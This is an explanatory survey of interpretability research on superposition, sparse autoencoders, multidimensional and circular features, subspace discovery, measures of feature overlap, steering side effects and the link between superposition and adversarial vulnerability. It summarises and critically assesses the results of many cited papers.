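SAEs assume that every feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels, Liao et al., 2024) defines features that need more than one direction. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent parts of a location. Days of the week arranged in a circle can't be split in either way. On a circle, x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y, and no rotation makes the two coordinates independent.

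An SAE splits a circular representation of the days of the week into separate latents, because activations can't be negative and every active latent adds to the penalty. With enough latents, the penalty is lowest when each day has its own. These latents are easy to label, but only the angles between their decoder directions still show that Tuesday lies between Monday and Wednesday.

To recover features split across several latents, Engels and colleagues grouped latents that had similar directions or responded to the same tokens, then reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. They found circles for days, months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. They then tested models on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months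 correctly, while Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143 correctly. Interventions indicated that both models use the circles to work out the answers. GPT-2 also has a circle of days but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as by guessing, so a geometric pattern in a model's activations doesn't prove that the model can compute with it.

Engels and colleagues revise the idea of superposition so that an activation is a sum of many low-dimensional features, each in its own subspace, with the subspaces nearly orthogonal. Such a code is both factored and superposed. The number of features guaranteed to fit still grows exponentially with the layer's width, but the exponent is divided by the square of the largest feature's dimension. If the features are planes instead of lines, the layer must be roughly four times as wide for a similar guarantee.

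### Finding subspaces without labels

The vary-one analysis of Shai and colleagues works only when the factors are known, and nobody knows those of a language model. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) introduced neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), which needs only activations.

The method assumes that features come in independent groups and that at most one feature in each group is active at a time, as with the values of a factor. To see how a network represents these features, Huang and Hahn trained the toy model of Elhage and colleagues on two such groups of 20 features, with 12 dimensions available. The network represented each group in its own five-dimensional subspace. The two subspaces were orthogonal, but feature directions within each one overlapped. Earlier experiments with correlated features had only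 suggested this semi-distributed arrangement.

NDM looks for a rotation that exposes these subspaces. It multiplies every activation by an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate or reflect the space, and cuts the resulting list of coordinates into blocks. For each activation and each block, it measures the distance to the nearest other activation within that block. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ (distance from activation n to its nearest neighbour in block s),

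where N is the number of activations.

The points in a block that contains exactly one group lie along a few lines, one for each feature. If the block mixes groups, the points spread over a plane or a higher-dimensional space, so they are farther apart. For example, 10,000 points scattered along a line of length 1 are on average about 0.00005 from their nearest neighbour, compared with about 0.005 for 10,000 points scattered over a square of side 1.

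Gradient descent can't adjust the size of the blocks, so NDM starts with small, equal blocks and merges some of them during training. It regularly estimates the mutual information between blocks, which is how much knowing one block reduces uncertainty about another. If two blocks share too much information for their size, NDM merges them and continues training. In the toy model, NDM found subspaces close to the true ones in every configuration tested.

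Huang and Hahn tested partitions in GPT-2 using five pieces of information that earlier research had traced through the model, such as the previous token or the position of a sentence's subject. They replaced the contents of one subspace with its contents on a changed input and measured the effect on the output. In a good partition, nearly all of the effect should come from one subspace. They measured this concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when the effect is spread evenly and close to 1 when it is concentrated. NDM averaged 0.71, clusters of SAE latents 0.56, principal components at most 0.38 and a random rotation 0.21.

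NDM's lead over SAE clusters is less secure than the averages suggest. The 0.71 comes from the best of several NDM settings, chosen using these same tests, and the clusters beat NDM on two of the five tests before the scores were adjusted for the size or variance of the subspaces.

Larger models have no such well-known circuits, so Huang and Hahn next tested a conflict between the prompt and what the model had learned in training. The prompt contained the false statement that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, followed by the same sentence for the model to complete. Qwen2.5-1.5B repeated the false answer about 60% of the time. It always did so when the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace were replaced with those from a prompt about an invented person, which suggests that the subspace carries the model's learned information about Planck. A different, 64-dimensional subspace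 mattered only for copying from the prompt.

The blocks in these experiments had at least 32 dimensions, so GPT-2's 768 dimensions could hold at most 24 of them, and small factors must share a block. A more fundamental limit is that the blocks are exactly orthogonal. If a model has more factors than can be mutually orthogonal, as Engels and colleagues propose, no partition of this kind can separate them all.

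### When the same features look different

Overlap also makes networks harder to compare. A common way to compare two layers is to pair up their neurons and average the correlations within the pairs. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows that this method can make two networks with the same features look different. If a neuron in one network represents a single feature and its partner mixes n independent features equally, including that one, their correlation is only 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features.

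In one experiment, pairs of toy networks were trained on the same 64 features from different random starting weights. The networks in each pair arranged their shared features differently, and almost no neuron had a match with similarity above 0.5 in the other network. When an SAE was trained on each network and the latents were compared instead, similarity rose sharply for networks with 16 or 32 neurons, approaching 1 for those with 32. It fell for networks with eight neurons, perhaps because these had few features in common.

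Results for image classifiers were similar but less consistent. SAEs raised the similarity between two vision transformers at both layers tested. They also raised the similarity between two ResNet50s, an older type of image network, at a deep layer, but lowered it at an intermediate one.

Pairing neurons also penalises codes that differ only by a rotation. If one network's neurons hold x and y and another's hold (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, no pair has a correlation above 0.71, even though neither network superposes features. Linear regression avoids this because a weighted sum can undo a rotation. Longon and colleagues found that regression generally predicted one network's neurons better from the other network's SAE latents than from its neurons. Latents also predicted activity in one person's visual cortex better than neurons did, by 13.9% for ResNet50 and 3.5% for the vision transformer,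 with consistent results for three other people. But using latents for both networks made the regression worse, except in the largest toy networks.

The explanation is well supported for the toy networks because their features are known. Longon and colleagues acknowledge that in real networks, an SAE may create the similarity instead of uncovering it. For example, two SAEs trained on the same images could both learn latents for common kinds of picture, even if the networks represent those pictures differently.

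### Must every computation use linear features?

SAEs and NDM both search for variables that occupy directions or flat subspaces. Many variables do, but some interpretability researchers reject the stronger claim that all of a network's computation uses a fixed set of such variables. Finding more examples with these methods can't establish that claim, because the methods don't search for any other kind of variable.

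A system can also act on knowledge without storing it as a variable. A chess program may choose a move because it scores highest in a search through thousands of continuations. The program records the choice, but the reason for it is spread over the whole search, and no single activation represents it. A network could follow a rule through many small circuits in the same way. Even when a feature exists, it may explain little. Finding that a network recognises Arabic with an Arabic feature doesn't tell us how the feature detects Arabic. Some variables, such as a counter inside a longer calculation, may not correspond to anything recognisable in the input, so researchers who label latents by the text that activates them would probably misread these variables.

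The usual reply is that SAEs don't need every important variable to be linear. If many are, an SAE can still find worrying ones, and researchers can test them one at a time with interventions. The circle of weekdays also fits a broader linear account, since it lies in a plane, but an account becomes hard to test if it is broadened to fit each counterexample. The objection matters most for proposals to show that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking each one, because the list would omit any dangerous tendency that has no feature of its own.

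### Side effects of steering

Steering adds a multiple a of one feature's direction wᵢ to the activation. In the toy model, this changes the readout of every other feature j by

a(wⱼ · wᵢ).

The change is zero if the two directions are at right angles. With red, green and blue at 120 degrees, adding red at strength 1 to a pure green input lowers the readout for green from 1 to 1/2. Removing a feature can also weaken others. If we delete everything along wᵢ, a feature whose direction has a dot product of c with wᵢ keeps 1 − c² of its readout. Erasing red from a pure green input therefore lowers the readout for green from 1 to 3/4.

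Networks tolerate ordinary interference because their thresholds suit the feature strengths that normally occur. Steering often goes far beyond those strengths. Suppose a layer with 2,304 dimensions holds a million features in random directions, and someone adds one of them at ten times its normal strength. A typical readout of another feature changes by about 0.2, but about 60 readouts rise by more than 0.8, nearly as much as if their features were present. Real directions aren't random, and the side effects may fall mostly on related concepts. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, steering towards "December" would also raise "Christmas", which an observer could easily mistake for part of the intended effect.

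The editing score that Korznikov and colleagues used comes from RAVEL, a test designed to detect side effects. It transfers selected latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives its language as French. The score is the average of the two results, so a method that always changed the country but spoiled half of the other facts would still score 0.75, slightly more than the trained SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with SAE latents as controlled damage to the model and consider it more useful for research than for products.

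When two features are orthogonal, changing one doesn't directly change the other at the layer where someone intervenes, but the two can still interact in later layers. If a neuron in a later layer computes the AND of colour and shape, changing the colour will still change what the network does with the shape.

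## Measuring networks that lie between the two codes

Overlap and factoring are separate properties, so a network can lie between the two codes in more than one way. Some of its features may each have their own dimension while others share dimensions, and it may represent some factors separately and others only in combination. Researchers can push small networks toward either code, but each of their measures captures only part of the result.

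### Settings that change the code

| Setting | Usual effect | Where researchers can set it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature sparsity | Rarer features share dimensions more | Synthetic data only |
| Dependence between factors | A factored code gives way to a joint one | Synthetic data only |
| Layer width | A narrower layer has to overlap features or drop them | Any network they train |
| Bottleneck | The same, at one chosen point in the network | Any network they train or modify |
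| Weight decay | Less overlap, if the features are independent | Any network they train |

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues sets sparsity directly, as the probability that a feature is zero. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) instead sets any feature strength at or below a threshold S to zero, so a feature is active with probability 1 − S. At S = 0.9, one feature in ten is active, always with a strength above 0.9, whereas active features in the original model could have any strength between 0 and 1. Results from the two versions are therefore not exactly comparable.

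Nobody can set sparsity this way in real data, because that would require a list of the features. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026), which examines how networks lose old tasks while learning new ones, fixes its features in advance for this reason. The same limitation applies to controlling dependence between factors. Shai and colleagues controlled it by replacing a chosen share of tokens with noise. They could work out the effect on the factors only because they had designed the process that produced the tokens.

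The other three settings don't require known features, but their effects are harder to interpret. A narrower layer also has fewer weights, so it may perform worse for reasons unrelated to overlap. In the toy models of Liu and colleagues, weight decay changed the share of represented features smoothly, but most individual features had lengths close to 0 or 1, so an intermediate network represented some features almost fully and left others out. In the word model of Prieto and colleagues, where the features were correlated, weight decay strengthened the clusters of overlapping directions, so its effect on a language model is hard to predict.

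### Lengths and angles

The simplest measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension,

‖W‖² / d = (‖w₁‖² + ‖w₂‖² + … + ‖wₙ‖²) / d,

where ‖W‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries in W. If represented features have directions of length 1 and the rest have length 0, this is the number of represented features divided by the number of dimensions. The pentagon scores 5/2. In the toy model, the score stays near 1 and then near 2 over wide ranges of sparsity.

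This measure depends on scale. Doubling W and halving the weights that read from it quadruples the score without changing the function the network computes. The measure also fails for correlated features. In the word model, the squared lengths can add up to d no matter how many words share the space, which gives a score of 1. It also ignores angles, so two features in a two-dimensional layer score 1 whether their directions are perpendicular or identical.

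Subspace overlap, the average squared cosine of the angles between two factors' subspaces, does take angles into account. Low values are common in wide layers, since two random planes in 120 dimensions have an average overlap of 2/120, or about 0.017. Shai and colleagues' result is still informative because the factors' subspaces overlapped substantially before training.

The average overlap between pairs of factors can be low even in a crowded layer, but adding up each factor's overlaps with all the others reveals the crowding. Suppose a layer with 120 dimensions holds 120 two-dimensional factors, twice as many as can fit at right angles. The average overlap between pairs could be as low as 0.008, less than for random planes. Each factor's overlaps with the other 119 would then add up to about 1. In general, for M planes in d dimensions, the average total per plane is at least 2M/d − 1.

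Measuring subspace overlap also requires finding each factor's subspace. The vary-one analysis does this by varying one factor while holding the others fixed, which isn't possible when factors influence one another. For those cases, Shai and colleagues propose fitting a regression that predicts each factor's true probabilities from the activations, then taking the directions the regression uses. A linear readout can recover the factor from these directions, but the network may write it along different ones.

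### Counting effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a measure for networks whose true features are unknown. It uses the latents of an SAE and how strongly each one is active:

1. Add up each latent's strength over many inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives latent i a share pᵢ of the activity.
2. Compute the entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.
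3. Take F = exp(H(p)), the number of effective features.
4. Divide by the number of neurons N to get ψ = F/N.

If three latents have shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the entropy is 1.04 and F is 2.83. In a layer of two neurons, ψ is 1.41. Equal shares would give F = 3, and F approaches 1 as one latent's share approaches 1. Ecologists use the same formula to count the effective number of species in a habitat. It is one of a family of counts that differ in how much weight they give to rare items. In this example, counting the active latents gives 3, and 1/Σpᵢ², which gives more weight to common latents, gives 2.67.

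Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, so that ψ above 1 means superposition. They base this on Shannon's source coding theorem, but that theorem concerns the average length of messages that name one symbol at a time, whereas a layer may have to represent several features at once. If three features can combine freely, an exact linear readout needs three dimensions no matter how unevenly the network uses them, so an F of 2.83 is not the minimum number of neurons. It is safer to treat F as a count of features weighted by how much the network uses each one.

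Bereska and colleagues considered computing the entropy from principal components instead of latents, but activations from N neurons have at most N principal components, so the count could never exceed N. For the same reason, the dimension counts of Shai and colleagues can distinguish a factored code from a joint one but can't detect superposition.

### Does the count track superposition?

To validate ψ, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons, with sparsity from 0.001 to 0.999. They calculated reference values from the toy models' weights, then trained an SAE with 40 latents on each model's activations and estimated ψ from the SAE alone. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. Features per dimension worked about as well as ψ on the original weights, where both had a correlation of 0.99. But it failed on the SAE's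 weights, giving values of 0.1 to 0.7 where 1 to 4 was expected.

This shows that ψ can rank simple networks by superposition, at least when their features are independent. It doesn't show that the absolute values are right, since an estimate that was always double the true value would still correlate perfectly with it. The reference values also come from the weights, not from a test of how many features a decoder can recover.

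Absolute values of F depend on the SAE. If the latent with a share of 0.5 splits into two latents with 0.25 each, F rises from 2.83 to 4, although nothing in the network has changed. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) describe dictionary size as a choice of resolution. They argue that the resolution should match the finest distinctions the network has learned, but no established method finds that resolution.

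Bereska and colleagues tested this dependence with a network of 64 hidden neurons. Its inputs contained three groups of four bits and a signal that selected one group, and the network had to output whether the number of ones in that group was odd. They trained SAEs with half to 16 times as many latents as neurons. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the SAE grew. With a penalty of 0.01 it kept growing, probably because latents were splitting, and with a penalty of 10 the SAE suppressed the features altogether. A plateau is a useful check, but its height depends on the penalty. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks under identical SAE settings rather than reading ψ as a literal count.

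### What the count leaves out

F depends only on how much the network uses each latent, not on the latents' directions. The table compares the three measures on small codes. All directions have length 1, and every feature is equally active except where stated. The SAE recovers the true features in the first four codes. The last column is the sum of a feature's squared cosines with all the other features.

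| Code | Features per dimension | ψ | Total overlap of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three perpendicular features, three neurons | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Three features at 120 degrees in a plane, three neurons | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Three features at 120 degrees, two neurons | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| The same, with shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Thorpe's semi-local code, with one SAE latent per object | 1 | 2 | 0 |

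The second code has overlapping directions despite a spare dimension, and ψ doesn't detect the overlap. Such a code is plausible, since the transformers that Shai and colleagues studied also used overlapping activations within a factor when they had plenty of spare dimensions. In the fourth code, three features share two neurons and must overlap, but ψ is below 1 because one feature accounts for most of the activity. Uneven use is normal in language, where a few words are very common and most are rare.

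The last code is fully factored and has no overlap, but the SAE has learned the sixteen whole objects. Each share is 1/16, so F is 16 and ψ is 2 with eight neurons. A high ψ can therefore come from an SAE that has turned a factored code into a joint one. Similarly, if an SAE gives each weekday its own latent, the seven latents count as up to seven features, though together they form a single two-dimensional factor.

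None of these measures shows whether the features are factors. Disentanglement metrics test for that, but they need labelled factors. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023) also found, in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, that they can give entangled codes high scores. Most of these metrics match each factor to the neuron most informative about it, which allows one neuron to stand for two factors. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and 0 or 1 at random for blue circles and yellow squares. It predicts colour and shape, each with 75% accuracy. If the only other neuron is noise, the metric assigns both factors to the first.

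Metrics that examine neurons one at a time can also miss information in a combination of neurons. For example, if a factor is 1 exactly when two neurons differ, each neuron alone may carry no information about it, but the two together determine it. Mahon and colleagues assign each factor a different neuron and train a classifier to predict the factor from all the other neurons. If the classifier does almost as well as one that uses every neuron, the factor isn't confined to its assigned neuron. Their second metric predicts each factor from its assigned neuron alone, so it gives a low score to a factored code that has been rotated, even though the code would still count as orthogonal when measured by subspace overlap.

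### Compressed programs and a language model

Bereska and colleagues hoped to test ψ on transformers with known computations. They used Tracr, which converts short programs into transformer weights. One program reversed a sequence of digits and another sorted it. They added a bottleneck by replacing the activations x with ReLU(WᵀWx), where W compresses x into fewer dimensions. They trained W to preserve the model's outputs and internal activations.

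The reversal program originally used 45 dimensions but had only about 12 effective features, so ψ was about 0.3. Narrowing the bottleneck raised ψ towards 1 but no higher. With fewer than 12 dimensions, F fell along with the width, and performance declined and then collapsed. Sorting behaved the same way, with about 10 effective features. Transformers trained from scratch on the two tasks had the same numbers of effective features as the compiled ones.

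This is probably because these programs use most of their features on every input, so the features aren't sparse enough to share dimensions. If so, a bottleneck alone doesn't produce superposition, which agrees with the toy model. The result also supports ψ, because performance began to fail near the width at which ψ reached 1. But the experiment was meant to provide networks with many known levels of superposition, and it produced none with ψ above 1.

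The values for Pythia-70M, a small open language model, were very different. Bereska and colleagues ran 20,000 text samples through the model and used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents at each location. MLP blocks had the most effective features, followed by the residual stream and then attention. The number of effective features rose in the early layers, fell in the middle, and rose again before a final decline. Other researchers have found a similar early peak in intrinsic dimensionality, the number of dimensions needed to describe the shape that a layer's activations form.

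The feature count peaked in the second of the six MLP blocks, where about 21,000 latents were active, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the peak. The text gives the entropy-based count, F, as 5,600. A figure caption gives 10,000 features, 20 times the number of neurons, and the text also mentions 20-fold compression. The block's output has 512 dimensions, so ψ would be about 11 with 5,600 features and about 20 with 10,000. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

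Both figures are far above 1, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that this SAE uses many more latents than the layer has dimensions. It is less certain that the network has that many features, because splitting and latents for whole combinations would both raise the count. The comparison between MLP blocks and attention is also uncertain. The SAEs all had the same number of latents, but each was trained separately, and differences in how well they fit could account for some of the profile.

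### Little sign of superposition in forecasting

In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) looked for superposition in a one-layer version of PatchTST, a transformer that forecasts time series such as electricity use, road traffic and weather. PatchTST divides each series into short overlapping segments and treats them as tokens. If the neurons in the model's feed-forward layer held many overlapping features, a larger SAE should recover more of them and preserve the forecasts better. Yıldırım replaced the layer's activations with SAE reconstructions and compared the forecasts across eight datasets and four forecast lengths.

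An SAE with four times as many latents as neurons reconstructed the activations more accurately than one with half as many latents as neurons, but the forecast error differed by an average of only 0.214% between the two. Yıldırım also amplified the ten most active latents fivefold, which moved the forecasts by an average of about 0.03 standard deviations.

Zeroing all the layer's activations raised the error by less than 7%, or lowered it, in about half of the 32 settings, so no SAE could make much difference there. The electricity data provide a better test. For the shortest forecasts, removing the layer's output raised the error by 131%, while the small SAE raised it by 3.3% and the large one by 2.9%. With 128 latents for 256 neurons, the small SAE preserved nearly everything the layer contributed, which is good evidence that this layer needed few features.

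In the bigger SAEs, more than half of the latents were dead for the three longer traffic forecasts, but at most 7% were dead elsewhere. The paper's abstract also mentions that large parts of these SAEs were inactive, but this was true only for those three forecasts, so dead latents add little to the argument.

All the evidence comes from one layer, one random seed per model and, for the forecasting tests, one sparsity penalty. The layer was twice as wide as the residual stream. Yıldırım notes that superposition should be weakest in such a wide layer and considers its absence informative. But because the layer is so wide, the absence of superposition there is weak evidence about the residual stream, which had only 16 dimensions in some models. The one-layer model was less accurate than the published three-layer PatchTST on some data, with errors 5–8% higher for traffic. The results support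 the narrower claim that forecasts can be fairly accurate without strong superposition in the feed-forward layer. This may be because the benchmarks are easy, since simple linear models perform about as well.

Larger forecasting models may differ. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained SAEs on Chronos-T5-Large, a pretrained model with 710 million parameters, and removed 392 latents one at a time. Every removal made the forecasts worse. Single latents therefore matter in that model, but this doesn't show that it has more features than dimensions, so the finding is compatible with Yıldırım's result. In the last encoder layer, removing latents cumulatively improved the forecasts, even though removing each one alone had made them worse.

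### Cases that researchers can study now

Researchers can already compare real networks with more and less apparent superposition by training one architecture at several widths or levels of weight decay, then measuring ψ with the same SAE size, penalty and data. Bereska and colleagues made similar comparisons for dropout and adversarial training, and followed one network through grokking, a sudden late improvement on unseen data. When the weights supply the directions, researchers can measure overlap without an SAE, as Liu and colleagues did with the tokens in the output layer of language models.

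Measuring cases between a factored and a joint code still requires knowing the factors. An SAE can give each combination of factors its own latent whether or not the network does, and the vary-one analysis requires changing one factor at a time. Huang and Hahn's method finds subspaces without labels, but it constrains them to be orthogonal, so their overlap is always zero.

Researchers could connect the two kinds of study by training the transformers of Shai and colleagues on more factors than fit at right angles, because they could calculate the total overlap directly. They could then train SAEs on the same activations and check whether ψ rises with that overlap and stays the same when only the dependence between factors changes. Until someone does this, a difference in ψ between two language models could reflect more overlap, more joint features or more splitting by the SAE.

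## Effects on robustness

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network get it wrong. Tiny changes to the pixels in a picture of a truck can make an image classifier label it a car, although random changes of the same size rarely change the label. One well-known explanation is that networks rely on patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disrupt. A newer explanation is superposition, because when features overlap, an attacker can increase one feature's activation by changing many others. Robustness to damage depends more on how many neurons carry each feature than on this overlap.

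### How small changes add up

On an ordinary input, few of the features that overlap with feature i are active, so they interfere little with its readout. An attacker can change all the overlapping features at once and choose the sign of each change so that they all shift the readout in the same direction.

Suppose a layer holds n features in random directions in d dimensions, and an attacker can adjust each feature's strength up or down. The best attack on the readout for feature i changes every feature in proportion to its overlap with feature i. It moves the readout by about √(n/d) times the attack's length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), so its effect grows with the number of features per dimension. For example, with 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.1. An attack of length 0.1 changes a typical feature by only 0.001, but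 it raises the readout for feature i by about 1, as much as if the feature were fully present. A random change of the same length typically moves the readout by 0.01, because the contributions mostly cancel.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes their toy model more vulnerable to adversarial attacks, using attacks of up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks from the weights instead of following the gradient of the loss, because a ReLU that outputs zero also has a gradient of zero, which can hide a weakness. They were reluctant to guess how much of real networks' vulnerability comes from superposition.

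### The best attack on an overlapping code

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) derives the best attack on a simple linear classifier. The classifier compresses an input x into h = W_e x, gives each class c the score z_c = w_c · h, and predicts the class with the highest score.

Suppose the network currently chooses class j and the attacker wants class k. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes h by W_e δ, so it changes the margin z_k − z_j by

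(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = δ · W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

For a perturbation of fixed length, this dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way. The best perturbation is therefore

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Each column of W_e is the direction along which one input enters h. The formula changes each input in proportion to the dot product of its direction with w_k − w_j, even if that input is unrelated to classes j and k.

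Take five classes with one input each, where the correct class is the one with the largest input. The network writes and reads each class along the same direction, and the five directions form a regular pentagon. To turn class 1 into class 2, the attacker should change the inputs in these ratios:

| Input for class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon in two dimensions | −0.69 | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.12 |
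| Orthogonal code in five dimensions | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the pentagon, the attacker changes the inputs to classes 3 and 5 the most, though neither class is involved in the switch. The vector from w₁ to w₂ is only 18 degrees from class 3's direction but 54 degrees from class 2's. Class 5's direction is 18 degrees from the opposite of that vector, so the attacker lowers class 5's input.

Suppose the input is 1 for class 1 and 0 for the other classes. In the pentagon, an attack of length 0.37 changes the inputs to 0.86, 0.14, 0.22, 0 and −0.22 and produces a tie between classes 1 and 2. Class 1 still has by far the largest input, so it is still the correct answer, but a slightly stronger attack changes the network's answer to class 2. (If inputs can't be negative, a tie takes a length of 0.47.) In the orthogonal code, a tie takes a length of 0.71, and the inputs for classes 1 and 2 are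 then both 0.5. A stronger attack changes the network's answer to class 2, but it also makes class 2 the correct answer, so the result isn't an adversarial example.

### Attacks on trained networks

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a similar task, in which each class may have several inputs and the correct class is the one whose inputs have the largest total. They could therefore recompute the correct answer after every attack. They found attacks using projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that increases the loss, then shrinks the perturbation if it exceeds the allowed size.

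The PGD attacks had an average cosine similarity with the formula of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. Some agreement is expected, because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the margin. Attacks that don't use the network's gradient are a stronger test, and two of them had similarities of 0.79 and 0.55 with the formula in the networks with 90 classes.

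*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out that the formula also holds for any linear classifier, with or without superposition. The evidence that overlap causes the vulnerability comes from experiments that changed the overlap. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay orthogonal to the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

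With the width fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack also fell as the number of classes increased, from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight. More classes also mean more near-ties, which could make attacks easier even without any overlap. But with five dimensions, accuracy under attack was still 87.2% for ten classes, so near-ties can't explain most of the drop.

Attacks often transfer, meaning that an attack designed for one network also fools another. In the linear model, the best attack depends only on dot products between directions, so two networks whose directions differ by a rotation have the same best attacks. Correlations in the data make separately trained networks arrange their classes more similarly. When the inputs were uncorrelated, 5% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when classes were correlated in pairs and 98% when the correlations linked all the classes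 in a cycle.

### Vision transformers

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a narrow linear layer inserted just before the final scores. For each successful attack, they measured how much the altered pixels changed each class's score and compared this with the change predicted from the final weights, w_c · (w_k − w_j). They left out the original and target classes, whose scores have to move in known directions. In one attack that changed the classification from truck to car, the altered pixels also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score.

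| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between actual and predicted pushes | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation was highest when the classes overlapped most. The architecture partly explains this, because pixels can affect the scores only through the narrow layer. If that layer has two dimensions, its activations can vary only within a plane, so few patterns are possible.

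The correlations explain an attack's structure but not how vulnerable the network is. Accuracy under attack was almost the same at every width. With ten dimensions, there was little need for the ten classes to overlap, yet attacks still cut accuracy from 89% to 14%. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that a lack of capacity doesn't cause the vulnerability, because accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack didn't. The figures are also evidence against the idea that overlap between the final class directions determines how easy the network is to fool. The attacks may exploit overlap in earlier layers, which these measurements don't cover, or something else. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

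Similar patterns appeared in vision transformers that had no narrow layer and used 384 dimensions for ten classes. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 2 reduced the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that ordinary weight decay may create vulnerabilities, but this result, too, is about the structure of attacks, not their success.

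An attack's effect depends on how the class directions are arranged, not only on the number of classes and dimensions. Suppose three classes share a plane, with the directions for classes 1 and 2 perpendicular and the third halfway between them. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 leaves the third class's input unchanged. If we rotate the third direction by 90 degrees, so that it lies halfway between class 1 and the opposite of class 2, the same attack lowers the third class's input by 1.41, a larger change than in the inputs of classes 1 and 2. This may be one reason why results on compressed networks conflict. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that some researchers found compression helpful, while others found that its effect depends on the kind and degree of compression and on the attack.

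### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They argue that an attacker can exploit overlap between features at every layer of a deep network, since features falsely activated in one layer become inputs to the next.

Gorton and Lewis used toy models to test the relationship between superposition and adversarial vulnerability in both directions. They first used sparsity to control superposition in 30 models that each compressed 100 features into 20 neurons. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks calculated using Elhage and colleagues' method. The trend was similar for gradient attacks, except for a marked dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite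 pairs. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the dip, but it suggests that vulnerability depends on how the features overlap as well as how much they overlap in total.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs used to test the network. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the effect look smaller than it is, because sparser inputs activate fewer ReLUs, which gives an attack fewer paths to the output.

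They then used adversarial training to change robustness and measured the effect on superposition. Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data, and here those inputs accounted for half of the loss. At the same sparsity, the resulting networks were more robust and had fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks. In one comparison, the average overlap in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Elhage and colleagues had also reduced superposition this way, but to eliminate it they needed attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

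*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* repeated this result and found that adversarial training makes the network drop features. In its main test, 30 of the 100 features were made strong (multiplied by 6) and the other 70 weak (multiplied by 0.2). The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels, while the ordinary network kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

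The choice of data explains much of this result. At the highest sparsity, an average input has three active strong features with strengths of about 5.7, so its length is nearly 10. The attack is 10% as long, or nearly 1, while an active weak feature has a strength of only about 0.19. The attack can therefore erase a weak feature or create a false one five times as strong, so the network gains little by representing it. The study also used sparsity levels at which adversarial training was known to remove extra features. Below that range, both kinds of training drop most features, and above it both keep them all.

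Real networks are harder to test because researchers can't set their superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained SAEs on versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. They used reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition, reasoning that an SAE limited to a fixed number of active latents should do worse if the network has more features. The error was lower for more robust networks.

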